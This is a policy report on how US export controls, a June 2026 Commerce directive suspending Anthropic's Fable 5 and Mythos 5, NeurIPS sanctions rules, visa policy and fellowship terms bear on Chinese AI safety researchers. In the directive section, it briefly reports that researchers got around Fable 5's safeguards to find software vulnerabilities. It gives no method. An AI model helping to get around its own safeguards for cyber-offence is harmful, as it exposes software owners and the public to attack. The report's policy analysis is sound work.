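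Safety researchers also have reasons for secrecy that most computer scientists do not. A team that finds a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model may decide not to publish the method, and evaluators keep test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. This caution is sensible, but the work can lose its exclusion from export controls as a result. Even then, the team would need a licence only if the material contained controlled technology. A list of trick prompts probably would not, but a model's detailed answer on how to produce a controlled pathogen might.

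### Inside a frontier laboratory

The exclusions do not help AI companies much, because these companies keep their training code, unreleased models and many internal test results secret. Even so, in normal times a Chinese citizen can probably do most jobs at a US AI company without a licence, since the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Framework's controls on model parameters.

The exceptions matter for safety because they include testing models for dangerous abilities. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis from July 2026, argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology. Before a release, safety staff try to get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They often use an internal version with fewer safeguards than the public one. If the model gives a good answer, the company may have released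 controlled information to whoever ran the test.

Staff from some partner countries may qualify for an exception to the licence requirement. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the company has to apply for a licence for each person and keep them away from the controlled work while BIS decides. If a model's answer falls under ITAR, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects laboratories to respond by excluding Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related evaluations, but not from general use of the models.

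Just Security recommends that companies adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers already use to set out who may see what. Most staff would go through simple checks, people who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's parameters would face the most scrutiny. The company would also log staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Under such a plan, a Chinese safety researcher could keep doing most kinds of work, but questions about contacts in China would still burden people with family there more than others.

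No laboratory publishes how many Chinese staff it keeps off particular projects, so it's impossible to say how common such exclusions are.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

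On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company explained that evening in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer who sued over the order.)

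Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from using a capability that a Chinese model already offered.

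In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason, citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. There was also a report that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the report came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the issue.

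The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick cleared more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so on paper a Chinese employee of Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

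That oddity lasted four days. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. In return for the withdrawal, the company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity.

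### What the order meant for Chinese staff and fellows

The order applied based on immigration status, regardless of a person's job or conduct. It covered a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa who worked on Fable 5's safeguards, but not a Chinese-born colleague with a green card. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that cutting off foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

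Fellows were in a weaker position than employees. Someone on a stipend from a safety programme, with a mentor at Anthropic, may not be an employee of either organisation, so the 26 June exemption might not have covered them. A Chinese fellow whom it didn't cover would have lost access to the two models for the full 18 days, about a fifth of a 12-week programme. The harm was probably small in most cases, since few projects needed those models and Anthropic's others still worked.

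The larger effect may be on people's plans. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at US laboratories to return to China. There is no evidence yet of how many did. Because the order ended after 18 days, its influence would be hard to separate from that of visa policy or a better job offer.

Just Security, citing a report in The Information, says that before this dispute officials had considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order on AI after the industry objected. The order, dated 2 June, expressly rejected mandatory licensing of AI models, but Anthropic needed a licence ten days later.

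### The power that remains

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish it or ask for comments. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on his power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a separate power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

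Lawyers doubt that these powers extend that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into a model never sees its parameters, architecture or source code, so the company has not released the technology. BIS concluded in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. With enough questions, a foreign developer can extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its parameters. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

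Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control, and they would affect Chinese staff differently:

| What the government controls | Which Chinese staff and fellows it would affect |
|---|---|
| A model's parameters | Those who handle the parameters directly, such as engineers and some interpretability researchers |
| Dangerous answers | Mainly those who test models for cyber or weapons abilities |
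| Any use of the model | Everyone who is not a permanent resident or protected person |

The export rules apply most clearly to model parameters. The June order also covered the use of models, where the legal basis is weakest. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

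No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power does not settle it either, because it covers chips in data centres, not who may use a model.

In the 30 June letter, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Nothing prevents a similar letter to another company. A Chinese researcher who joins a US laboratory today can do most of the work, but could lose access to its best models within hours.

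### Closed US models and users in China

The June order changed little for researchers based in China, because Anthropic already did not offer its models there. The main barrier is the companies' own terms, not US law, which does not generally forbid an American company to sell chatbot access to a university in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude mainland China from the places where they offer their models to developers, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking connections from places it does not support.

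In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. The ban applies wherever the organisation operates, so a Chinese company's safety team in Singapore cannot use Claude even if every member is Singaporean. A Chinese doctoral student at Oxford can still use it.

The terms of service do little harm to interpretability research, because outsiders in any country cannot inspect a closed model's internals. They hinder evaluation more, because a researcher in China who follows them cannot test Claude or ChatGPT for deception, compare their safeguards with those of a Chinese model, or check an American paper's claims about either model.

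They also hinder experiments on open models, because researchers now use closed models as tools. A group in Wuhan repeating the *Assistant Axis* study could replace its two closed US models with DeepSeek or Qwen and check a sample of the judgements by hand. The experiment would still work, but any difference from the original results might come from the new judge model.

These limits do not stop everyone. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai, for example, tested closed American models. Smaller groups sometimes ask a co-author abroad to run the tests, or buy access from a reseller. A reseller's customers risk losing their accounts and can't be sure which model they are using. That uncertainty is a serious weakness in a safety evaluation, which is meant to measure one particular model.

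Some tests require more access than an ordinary account provides. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with those of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that they ran the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. An outside group can do that only if the developer agrees, and a Chinese institute is unlikely to get that agreement from a developer that will not sell it a subscription.

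### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and safety researchers also publish there. In March 2026 the US foundation that organises it published a handbook for authors submitting to the December meeting. The foundation had added a rule that NeurIPS could not provide services such as peer review and publishing to institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a US government search tool for checking names.

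The tool covered much more than the institutions with which Americans may not deal. US restrictions on Chinese organisations come from several lists, and the consequences differ a great deal:

| List | What it restricts | Effect on a research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (Treasury) | Almost all dealings, including services | Peer review and editing may be unlawful without permission |
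| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (Treasury) | Trading in the company's securities | None |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Supply of goods, software and technology under US export rules | None for work intended for publication |

Huawei, for example, is on the second and third lists. Neither list prevents its staff from submitting a paper, but the handbook's literal wording would have barred them from doing so.

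Chinese science bodies reacted within days. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national umbrella organisation for scientific societies, said it would stop paying for researchers to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop counting papers accepted there when evaluating researchers. The China Computer Federation called on researchers to boycott the conference by refusing to submit or review papers. The federation's conference rankings influence hiring and promotion at Chinese universities, so its opposition could affect careers.

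On 27 March the NeurIPS organisers apologised. They said the link went well beyond the restrictions the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers. The corrected rule applied only to people and institutions on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which includes very few AI research institutions.

The correction reopened the conference to researchers at Huawei and listed universities before the usual May deadline for papers. It could not restore the travel money or academic credit, which the Chinese association controlled. It is unclear whether the association changed its mind before December, and there does not yet appear to be a count of researchers from China who attended. If the number turns out to be lower than in earlier years, the dispute, visas and travel costs are all possible reasons.

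In 2019, after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering association IEEE similarly barred the company's staff from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, when the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In both cases, a scientific organisation went further than the law required because it feared breaking the law. Researchers at Chinese institutions can therefore lose opportunities that US law permits.

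### Writing papers with a listed university

The Entity List includes several Chinese universities with large computing departments, among them Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. It also includes organisations that work on AI safety. BIS added the AI company Zhipu in January 2025, less than a year after Zhipu signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on the dangers of advanced AI.

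A supplier needs a licence to send most of these institutions anything that falls under the US export rules, including ordinary items that could otherwise go to China without one. BIS often presumes that it will refuse the licence. But the exclusions for published work and fundamental research still apply, so a professor at Berkeley can write a safety paper with a student at Beihang. They can discuss methods, exchange drafts and study the same open-weight model, as long as they intend to publish.

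Export law becomes a problem when the project needs something that is not public. The professor could not simply ship a spare server to Harbin or send code that is meant to stay private. In safety research, sharing evaluations is particularly difficult. If an American group has a secret set of questions for detecting deception and wants Zhipu to run it on an unreleased model, the group may need a licence to send the questions. Publishing them would solve the legal problem, but Zhipu or anyone else could then train a model to pass the test. China drafted its own controls on AI technology exports in October 2026, so such a project may eventually have to comply with both countries' rules.

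The list names institutions, not their graduates. A former Beihang student who now works in Singapore is not a listed party, and colleagues there can treat that person like any other Chinese citizen. But giving controlled material to someone still employed by Beihang may amount to giving it to the university, even while that person is visiting a laboratory abroad. That affiliation can also lead to a visa refusal.

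Affiliation with an institution on the Entity List can deter collaborators even when the work is legal. US universities commonly screen foreign partners, and a match can send a project to the export-control office for review. A professor with two equally good applicants for a joint project may choose the one who needs no review. That decision leaves no record, so nobody knows how many safety papers went unwritten for this reason.

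## How US visa rules act on Chinese students and researchers

A Chinese citizen who studies in the United States and then takes an AI safety job there needs approval from US officials several times over six years or more. The US has no visa class for AI safety, so officials judge the applicant's former university, funding, field of study and plans. A researcher who has already been approved may need approval again after a trip home.

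### From a doctorate to a safety job

Suppose a computer science graduate in Shanghai has a doctoral place in California and hopes to join a safety laboratory afterwards. These are the usual steps:

| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 visa for the doctorate | A consular officer, after the university admits the student | Proclamation 10043, a security check, or doubt that the student will leave after the course |
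| Summer safety programme during the doctorate | The university | The work does not count as part of the degree |
| J-1 visa for a short programme, if the researcher still lives in China | An approved sponsor, then a consular officer | Lack of a sponsor, Proclamation 10043, or a delay |
| OPT after the degree | The university, then US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) | Too many days without work, or an employer that does not meet the conditions |
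| H-1B visa for a permanent job | USCIS, after an employer petitions | No willing employer, or bad luck in the lottery |

US law tells consular officers to presume that an F-1 or J-1 applicant wants to immigrate unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Officers made about 3 million refusals on this ground in fiscal year 2024, across all countries and most kinds of temporary visa, according to the U.S. State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*. A student who mentions hoping for a career at Anthropic may give the officer a reason to refuse the visa.

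A US visa only allows someone to travel to the border and ask to enter. A student whose visa expires can stay in the country while still studying, but needs a new visa to return from abroad. In 2018 the State Department began limiting Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. A student with a one-year visa who attends a conference in Europe may need another interview and security check to return.

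A doctoral student already in the US usually needs no new visa for a summer safety programme. The university can authorise paid work that forms part of the degree, normally after the first year. A researcher based in China would typically need a J-1 visa, which only organisations approved by the State Department can sponsor, and not every safety programme has access to a sponsor. If the Chinese or US government pays for the J-1 visit, the researcher normally has to spend two years in China before taking an H-1B job.

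After the doctorate, ordinary OPT allows unpaid work and self-employment, but the graduate may spend at most 90 days without work. The STEM extension requires a paying employer with a formal training plan, so a fellowship that pays only a stipend may not qualify.

Congress limits new H-1B workers to a combined 85,000 a year for most employers, and USCIS runs a lottery because demand is higher. In 2026 it began giving four entries to a job at the highest of four wage levels and one entry to a job at the lowest. This helps frontier companies, which pay very well. Universities and non-profit research organisations can hire outside the limit, and a non-profit safety laboratory may qualify if research is one of its fundamental activities.

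Some researchers can avoid the H-1B. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery. A researcher can also seek permanent residence through a national interest waiver, which applicants can petition for themselves, without an employer (National Foundation for American Policy, *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas*, 2026). However, people born in China usually wait years for a green card in this category and need some other right to stay in the meantime. The petition also shows that they wish to immigrate, which can count against them if they later apply for an F-1 or J-1.

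### What Proclamation 10043 covers

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. The text in the Federal Register's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) suspends the entry of Chinese citizens who meet three conditions:

- They want to enter on an F or J visa to study or do research above undergraduate level.
- They receive funding from a certain kind of Chinese institution, or they work, study or do research there, or did so in the past.
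- That institution "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy.

The proclamation defines this strategy as China's efforts to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to its military. It does not define what counts as support. Applicants who have never done military work can still be barred because they earned a bachelor's degree, however long ago, from a university considered to support the strategy.

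It is less clear whether past funding counts. The proclamation mentions only people who receive funding now, but guidance from the University of Massachusetts (2020, updated August 2024) also includes people who received it in the past. The difference could matter to someone who once held a Chinese government scholarship.

US permanent residents are exempt, as are the spouses of US citizens and permanent residents. Officials can also exempt people whose entry would serve the national interest, and people in a field that would not contribute to military-civil fusion. A philosophy or public policy student who works on AI governance has a plausible claim to the field exemption, but an interpretability researcher's claim is much weaker because the same computer science skills have military uses. The government has not announced a general exemption for safety research.

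The proclamation covers only F and J visas, so a graduate of a listed university can still apply for an H-1B. However, an officer may refuse any kind of visa on suspicion of espionage or of evading export controls.

The White House presented the order as a way to stop China using graduate students to steal American technology. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, argued that the order might be redundant, since export controls and visa security checks already protected university research. Burke objected that officers judge the institution instead of the individual. He cited an Australian study that found well over a hundred Chinese institutions with notable military or intelligence ties, and concluded that a broad reading of the order would cover nearly all major Chinese universities, if not all of them. Some members of Congress thought the order too weak. The American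 Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to bar most Chinese nationals from graduate study and postdoctoral work in any STEM field.

### How officers apply an unpublished list

The proclamation lets the Secretary of State identify the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion". The State Department has not published the list of institutions. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests this is because publishing the list would help the Chinese government work around it.

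Applicants learn about the criteria mainly from each other's refusals. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, a 2021 report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes a refusal sheet on which an officer gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology". Another applicant told the newspaper that the sheet was already printing when he named his university, before he could explain himself. China Daily has an interest in making the policy look arbitrary, but the proclamation's wording allows refusal based on a university's name alone.

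Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* advised students to continue their applications, since most should be eligible. The American Council on Education, which represents US universities, also understood that the proclamation affected only a small number of graduate students, but it told The PIE News that more transparency would help students and institutions. An applicant who thinks a consular officer refused a visa by mistake has little recourse, because US courts generally do not review these refusals.

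The proclamation stays in force until a president terminates it. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and Kang reports in *Visa Restrictions and the Scrutiny of Chinese Scholars in the United States* that it still leads to refusals and revocations without a clear pattern.

### Estimates and official refusals

CSET's widely quoted estimate is that the proclamation blocks 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that it mainly targets 11 civilian universities on the Entity List, including Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. According to those universities' reports, about 2,847 graduates went straight to further study in the United States in 2019. The researchers raised that figure to allow for people who had worked first, held Chinese government scholarships or had been employed by a company with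 military links.

The researchers' low confidence in the result was justified because four of the 11 universities reported how many graduates went abroad but not how many chose the United States. The researchers applied the 32% average from the other seven universities to these four. The resulting estimates account for 1,353 of the 2,847 students, nearly half, including 724 from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

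The researchers call 2,850 a lower bound, but it could also be too high. It counts every graduate who went to the US as blocked, although some will have chosen business or another exempt field. But the true number would be much larger if officers also refuse graduates of Tsinghua or Peking University.

The proclamation affects graduate students, mostly in science and engineering. About 18,700 Chinese citizens began graduate courses in these fields in autumn 2019, and the estimate equals 16–27% of that group. It equals about 1% of the roughly 370,000 Chinese students in the US at the time. About three quarters of those affected were probably heading for master's degrees. Of the Chinese students who completed US doctorates in 2017 after taking a first degree in China, about 10% came from the 11 universities.

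CSET's estimate includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal, whereas official figures count only refused applications. In fiscal year 2021 officers refused 1,964 applications under the proclamation, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm. Only 47 people overcame a refusal that year. The U.S. State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for 2022 and the U.S. State Department's *Table XIX* for 2023 combine all presidential proclamations that suspend entry, as do the figures for 2024:

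| Fiscal year | Temporary visa refusals under presidential proclamations | Refusals over espionage, sabotage or technology transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,764 | 351 |
| 2023 | 1,209 | 223 |
| 2024 | 1,102 | 136 |

These numbers cover all nationalities, so the first column is an upper limit on recorded refusals under Proclamation 10043. Graduates of the listed universities may have stopped applying, as Burke had warned they might, so the fall in refusals does not show that officers became more lenient.

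About 48,000 scholars from China were at US universities in 2018–19, and around 71% of international scholars held J visas. Zwetsloot and colleagues found no public data on where the Chinese scholars had studied or what they worked on. The missing data matter for AI safety because postdoctoral researchers and visiting doctoral students usually come on J-1 visas.

### Security checks and twelve-week programmes

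An applicant whom the proclamation does not cover may still have to wait for a security check. A visa officer who thinks the applicant's work could involve sensitive technology can ask Washington for a review known as Visas Mantis. Several agencies then look for signs that the applicant might pass controlled technology to another country. In the meantime, the officer formally refuses the visa under section 221(g), a provision for incomplete applications, and can issue it later if the check finds nothing.

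Officers made about 810,000 such refusals for temporary visas in fiscal year 2024, and applicants overcame about 672,000, including some from earlier years. Most cases therefore seem to end in a visa, but the figures include applicants from every country, many of whom had only forgotten a document.

The State Department does not publish average waits for Chinese AI researchers, and the most detailed public measurements are old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that science students and scholars waited an average of 67 days for a Mantis review in 2003. By November 2004, after the government streamlined the process, the average was about 15 days.

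A doctoral student who receives an offer in April and starts in late August would have time for either a 15-day or a 67-day check. A 12-week programme leaves much less time for delays. If it offers a place ten weeks before the start, and the sponsor's paperwork and the interview take three weeks, a 15-day check would finish almost five weeks before the programme begins. A 67-day check would finish more than two and a half weeks after it begins, and the fellow would miss over a fifth of it. A university can often postpone admission by a term or a year, but a summer programme may have no later place to offer, and a mentor may have other plans by then.

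The uncertainty can do harm even if the check turns out to be short. An applicant does not know whether to give up a flat or turn down another job, and an organiser does not know whether the place will be filled. An organiser who has lost a fellow to a late visa may well prefer someone already in the country next time.

### The 2025 plan to revoke Chinese students' visas

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the State Department would "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students (Ma and Binkley, *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*, 2025). The plan targeted students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and those in "critical fields", but the government did not define either term. An analyst at the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, estimated that the plan could affect more than 150,000 of the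 283,025 students from mainland China and Hong Kong.

The government justified the plan on national security grounds. The US-China Education Trust, which promotes exchanges between the two countries, replied that the plan would deprive American employers and universities of some of the best global talent.

Such mass revocations do not appear to have followed. In August 2025 President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as it had. Kang writes that the administration partly scaled back the revocation plan under pressure from universities, industry and trade negotiators, but continued to scrutinise Chinese applicants more closely.

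The government revoked many visas, but the published totals cover all nationalities. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's State Department has revoked over 80,000 nonimmigrant visas since January* (2025), an official said the most common grounds were assault, theft and drink-driving. The total later passed 100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*. There is no public count of Chinese students who lost their visas because of Party connections or their field of study.

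The evidence is better for 2020. The Express Tribune reported that, according to a State Department spokeswoman, the department had revoked more than 1,000 Chinese citizens' visas under Proclamation 10043 by 8 September that year. She described the people affected as "high-risk graduate students and research scholars" and said they were a small subset of those who came to the US.

The US government can revoke a student's visa even halfway through a doctorate. The Congressional Research Service notes that a person whose visa is revoked while they are in the US may be deportable. By law, courts can review the revocation only if it is the sole ground on which the government tries to deport the person. The student may be able to stay and contest the case, but leaving the country would be a serious risk.

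### The $100,000 H-1B fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions. He argued that companies were using the visa to replace American workers with lower-paid foreign ones. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the fee generally applied only if the worker had to obtain the visa at a consulate abroad. Extensions were exempt, as were changes of status inside the United States if the worker stayed in the country until USCIS approved the change.

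The researcher from Shanghai could therefore have moved from a doctorate to OPT and then to an H-1B without incurring the fee, although a trip home might have triggered it, depending on its timing. A laboratory or university that recruited someone directly from Beijing would have had to pay, even though universities are exempt from the annual H-1B limit.

The fee was a particular problem for graduates of universities covered by Proclamation 10043. An H-1B job at an American university was one of the few ways they could still enter as researchers, and most academic groups could not afford the fee.

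Twenty states sued, arguing, according to the law firm Fredrikson, that the policy was illegal and would leave public universities, schools and health services short of staff. Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, struck down the measures that put the fee into effect, in a ruling that applied nationwide. A judge in Washington had upheld the fee in a separate case in December 2025. The government appealed against Sorokin's ruling, but on 24 July 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal (*Order of Court*, 2026).

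The president had also written a time limit into the fee. Without an extension, it would have run out in September 2026.

### The four-year limit on student stays

On 17 July 2026 DHS published a rule limiting most F and J visitors to stays of up to four years. At present they can stay for as long as they keep to the terms of their programme, an arrangement called "duration of status". DHS called this a loophole that let people stay "indefinitely without routine government oversight" (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). It also said fixed terms would help it detect fraud and protect national security.

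Under the rule, anyone who needed more than four years, including most doctoral students, would have had to ask the government for an extension. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, called the rule "odd" because a typical doctorate takes longer than that, Connolly and Rose reported in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (2026). The rule would also have made it harder to change subject or take a second degree at the same level, which could have affected a physicist who wanted to retrain in machine learning.

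Burke's analysis of a similar 2020 proposal gives an idea of the delays. DHS expected over 300,000 extension requests a year, and USCIS was then taking an average of five and a half months to process the form. Students would have needed one extension for OPT and another for its STEM period. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal in 2021.

The 2026 rule never took effect. University associations and labour unions sued in August, and Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Boston postponed the rule on 14 September, a day before it was due to start. DHS appealed, as Alonso reported in *DHS Appeals Block on International Student Time Limits* (2026). The government told the court that the rule was critical for national security, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule*.

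On 16 November Saylor struck down the whole rule. He wrote that DHS had not explained how a discretionary renewal after four years would meaningfully help it find fraud, or why the benefits outweighed the "immense costs" of abandoning the existing system. He also found that DHS had exceeded the authority Congress gave it (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, 2026).

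DHS's autumn appeal concerns only the September order, and the appeals court put that appeal on hold on 13 November. The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026) recorded no appeal against the final judgment by 18 November. On 4 December, 中国侨网's *美国高校国际学生人数持续下降* (2026), a report on falling international enrolment at US universities, still described the rule as rejected by the court for the time being. Duration of status therefore remains in place, though DHS may still appeal or write a new rule.

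The rule may have discouraged some people anyway. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the rule had heightened concerns among Chinese citizens studying in the US or planning to. The proposed OPT fee could have a similar effect, because the university would pay the $70,000 and so would have a reason to discourage foreign graduates from applying. The fee was still a proposal in early December.

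### Visa and enrolment counts

The Institute of International Education (IIE), a non-profit that surveys US universities, counted around 370,000 students from China in 2018–19, about 277,000 in 2023–24 and 266,000 in 2024–25. The 2023–24 total included about 123,000 graduate students and 62,000 people on Optional Practical Training (OPT), who had finished their degrees and were working. The total can stay high for a year or two after new arrivals fall, because earlier students are still on OPT.

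The State Department issued far fewer F-1 visas to Chinese and Indian citizens between May and August 2025, according to a report by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. Some of the fall may reflect lost appointments, because the department stopped scheduling new student interviews for about three weeks from late May while it expanded checks of applicants' social media accounts. The report said that restricting visas for Chinese students would benefit American students and national security. A Global Times editorial, reprinted by People's Daily Online as *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), called this argument a pretext for discrimination.

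For autumn 2026, IIE's survey of more than 800 universities found 9% fewer international students than a year earlier and 15% fewer new ones. The universities blamed visa procedures, travel restrictions, cost and competition from other countries. The percentages cover all nationalities, and the survey did not measure how much each cause contributed.

None of these counts shows how many people study or work on AI safety. The U.S. State Department's *Nonimmigrant Visa Issuances by Nationality* gives monthly totals for each nationality and visa class, but not the holder's field or level of study. A first-year music undergraduate and a doctoral student in machine learning each count as one F-1 visa. Renewals are counted in the same way as first visas. IIE asks about fields of study, but it groups computer science with mathematics. Neither source would show a drop of a few dozen people in AI safety,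 although that could be a large loss to a field that trains newcomers in small groups.

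## Which safety programmes a Chinese researcher can join

Most safety programmes in the United States and Britain accept applicants of any nationality. They differ much more in whether they help foreign fellows get a visa, which often determines whether someone based in China can take up an offer.

### Terms of the main programmes

MATS now runs three cohorts a year in Berkeley and London, and its *Frequently asked questions* sets out the terms for the cohort starting in January 2027. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of research with a mentor from the company, mostly using open-weight models and public interfaces. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot lasting almost five months.

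In Britain, ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge for technical and policy research, described in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trains policy researchers in London and gives its latest terms in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, offers jobs instead of fellowships. Its *Careers* gives the rules on nationality, and its *Expression of Interest*, a call for technical staff, gives the salaries.

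| Programme | Nationality rule | Location and remote option | Visa support | Pay | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | None | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing and travel | 19 January to 10 April 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows | None, but fellows need permission to work in the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley, London, or remote within those three countries | None | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Cohorts from May and July 2026 |
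| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not in the public announcement | Berkeley or remote | Not in the public announcement | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 |
| ERA | None | Cambridge; remote in some cases | Sponsors and pays for visas | £10,000 for ten weeks, plus travel | 18 January to 26 March 2027 |
| GovAI | None stated | London, in person | Sponsors three-month temporary work visas | £12,000 for three months, plus travel support | 8 June to 28 August 2026 |
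| AISI | Almost none for technical jobs; civil service rules for others | London or another UK government office | Sponsors visas for technical jobs | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 a year for technical jobs | No fixed cohorts |

### Exclusion by nationality and exclusion in effect

AISI is the only one of the six with a published rule that excludes people by citizenship. Its non-technical staff must be Commonwealth citizens, have permanent residence in Britain or settled status under the scheme for EU citizens, or meet some other civil service criterion. A policy analyst in Beijing would normally be ineligible, but a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Britain would qualify. For technical jobs, AISI can hire "almost all nationalities", but it does not name the exceptions.

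Anthropic requires its fellows to have permission to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada, and to stay in that country during the programme. The rule doesn't mention citizenship, so a Chinese citizen with a Canadian work permit qualifies. But most people in China don't have permission to work in any of the three countries. The usual way to get it is through an employer who sponsors a visa, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows.

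Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time employees but not for fellows, and more than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. A researcher in Beijing can therefore get Anthropic's help with a visa only if they are already good enough to be hired without the training.

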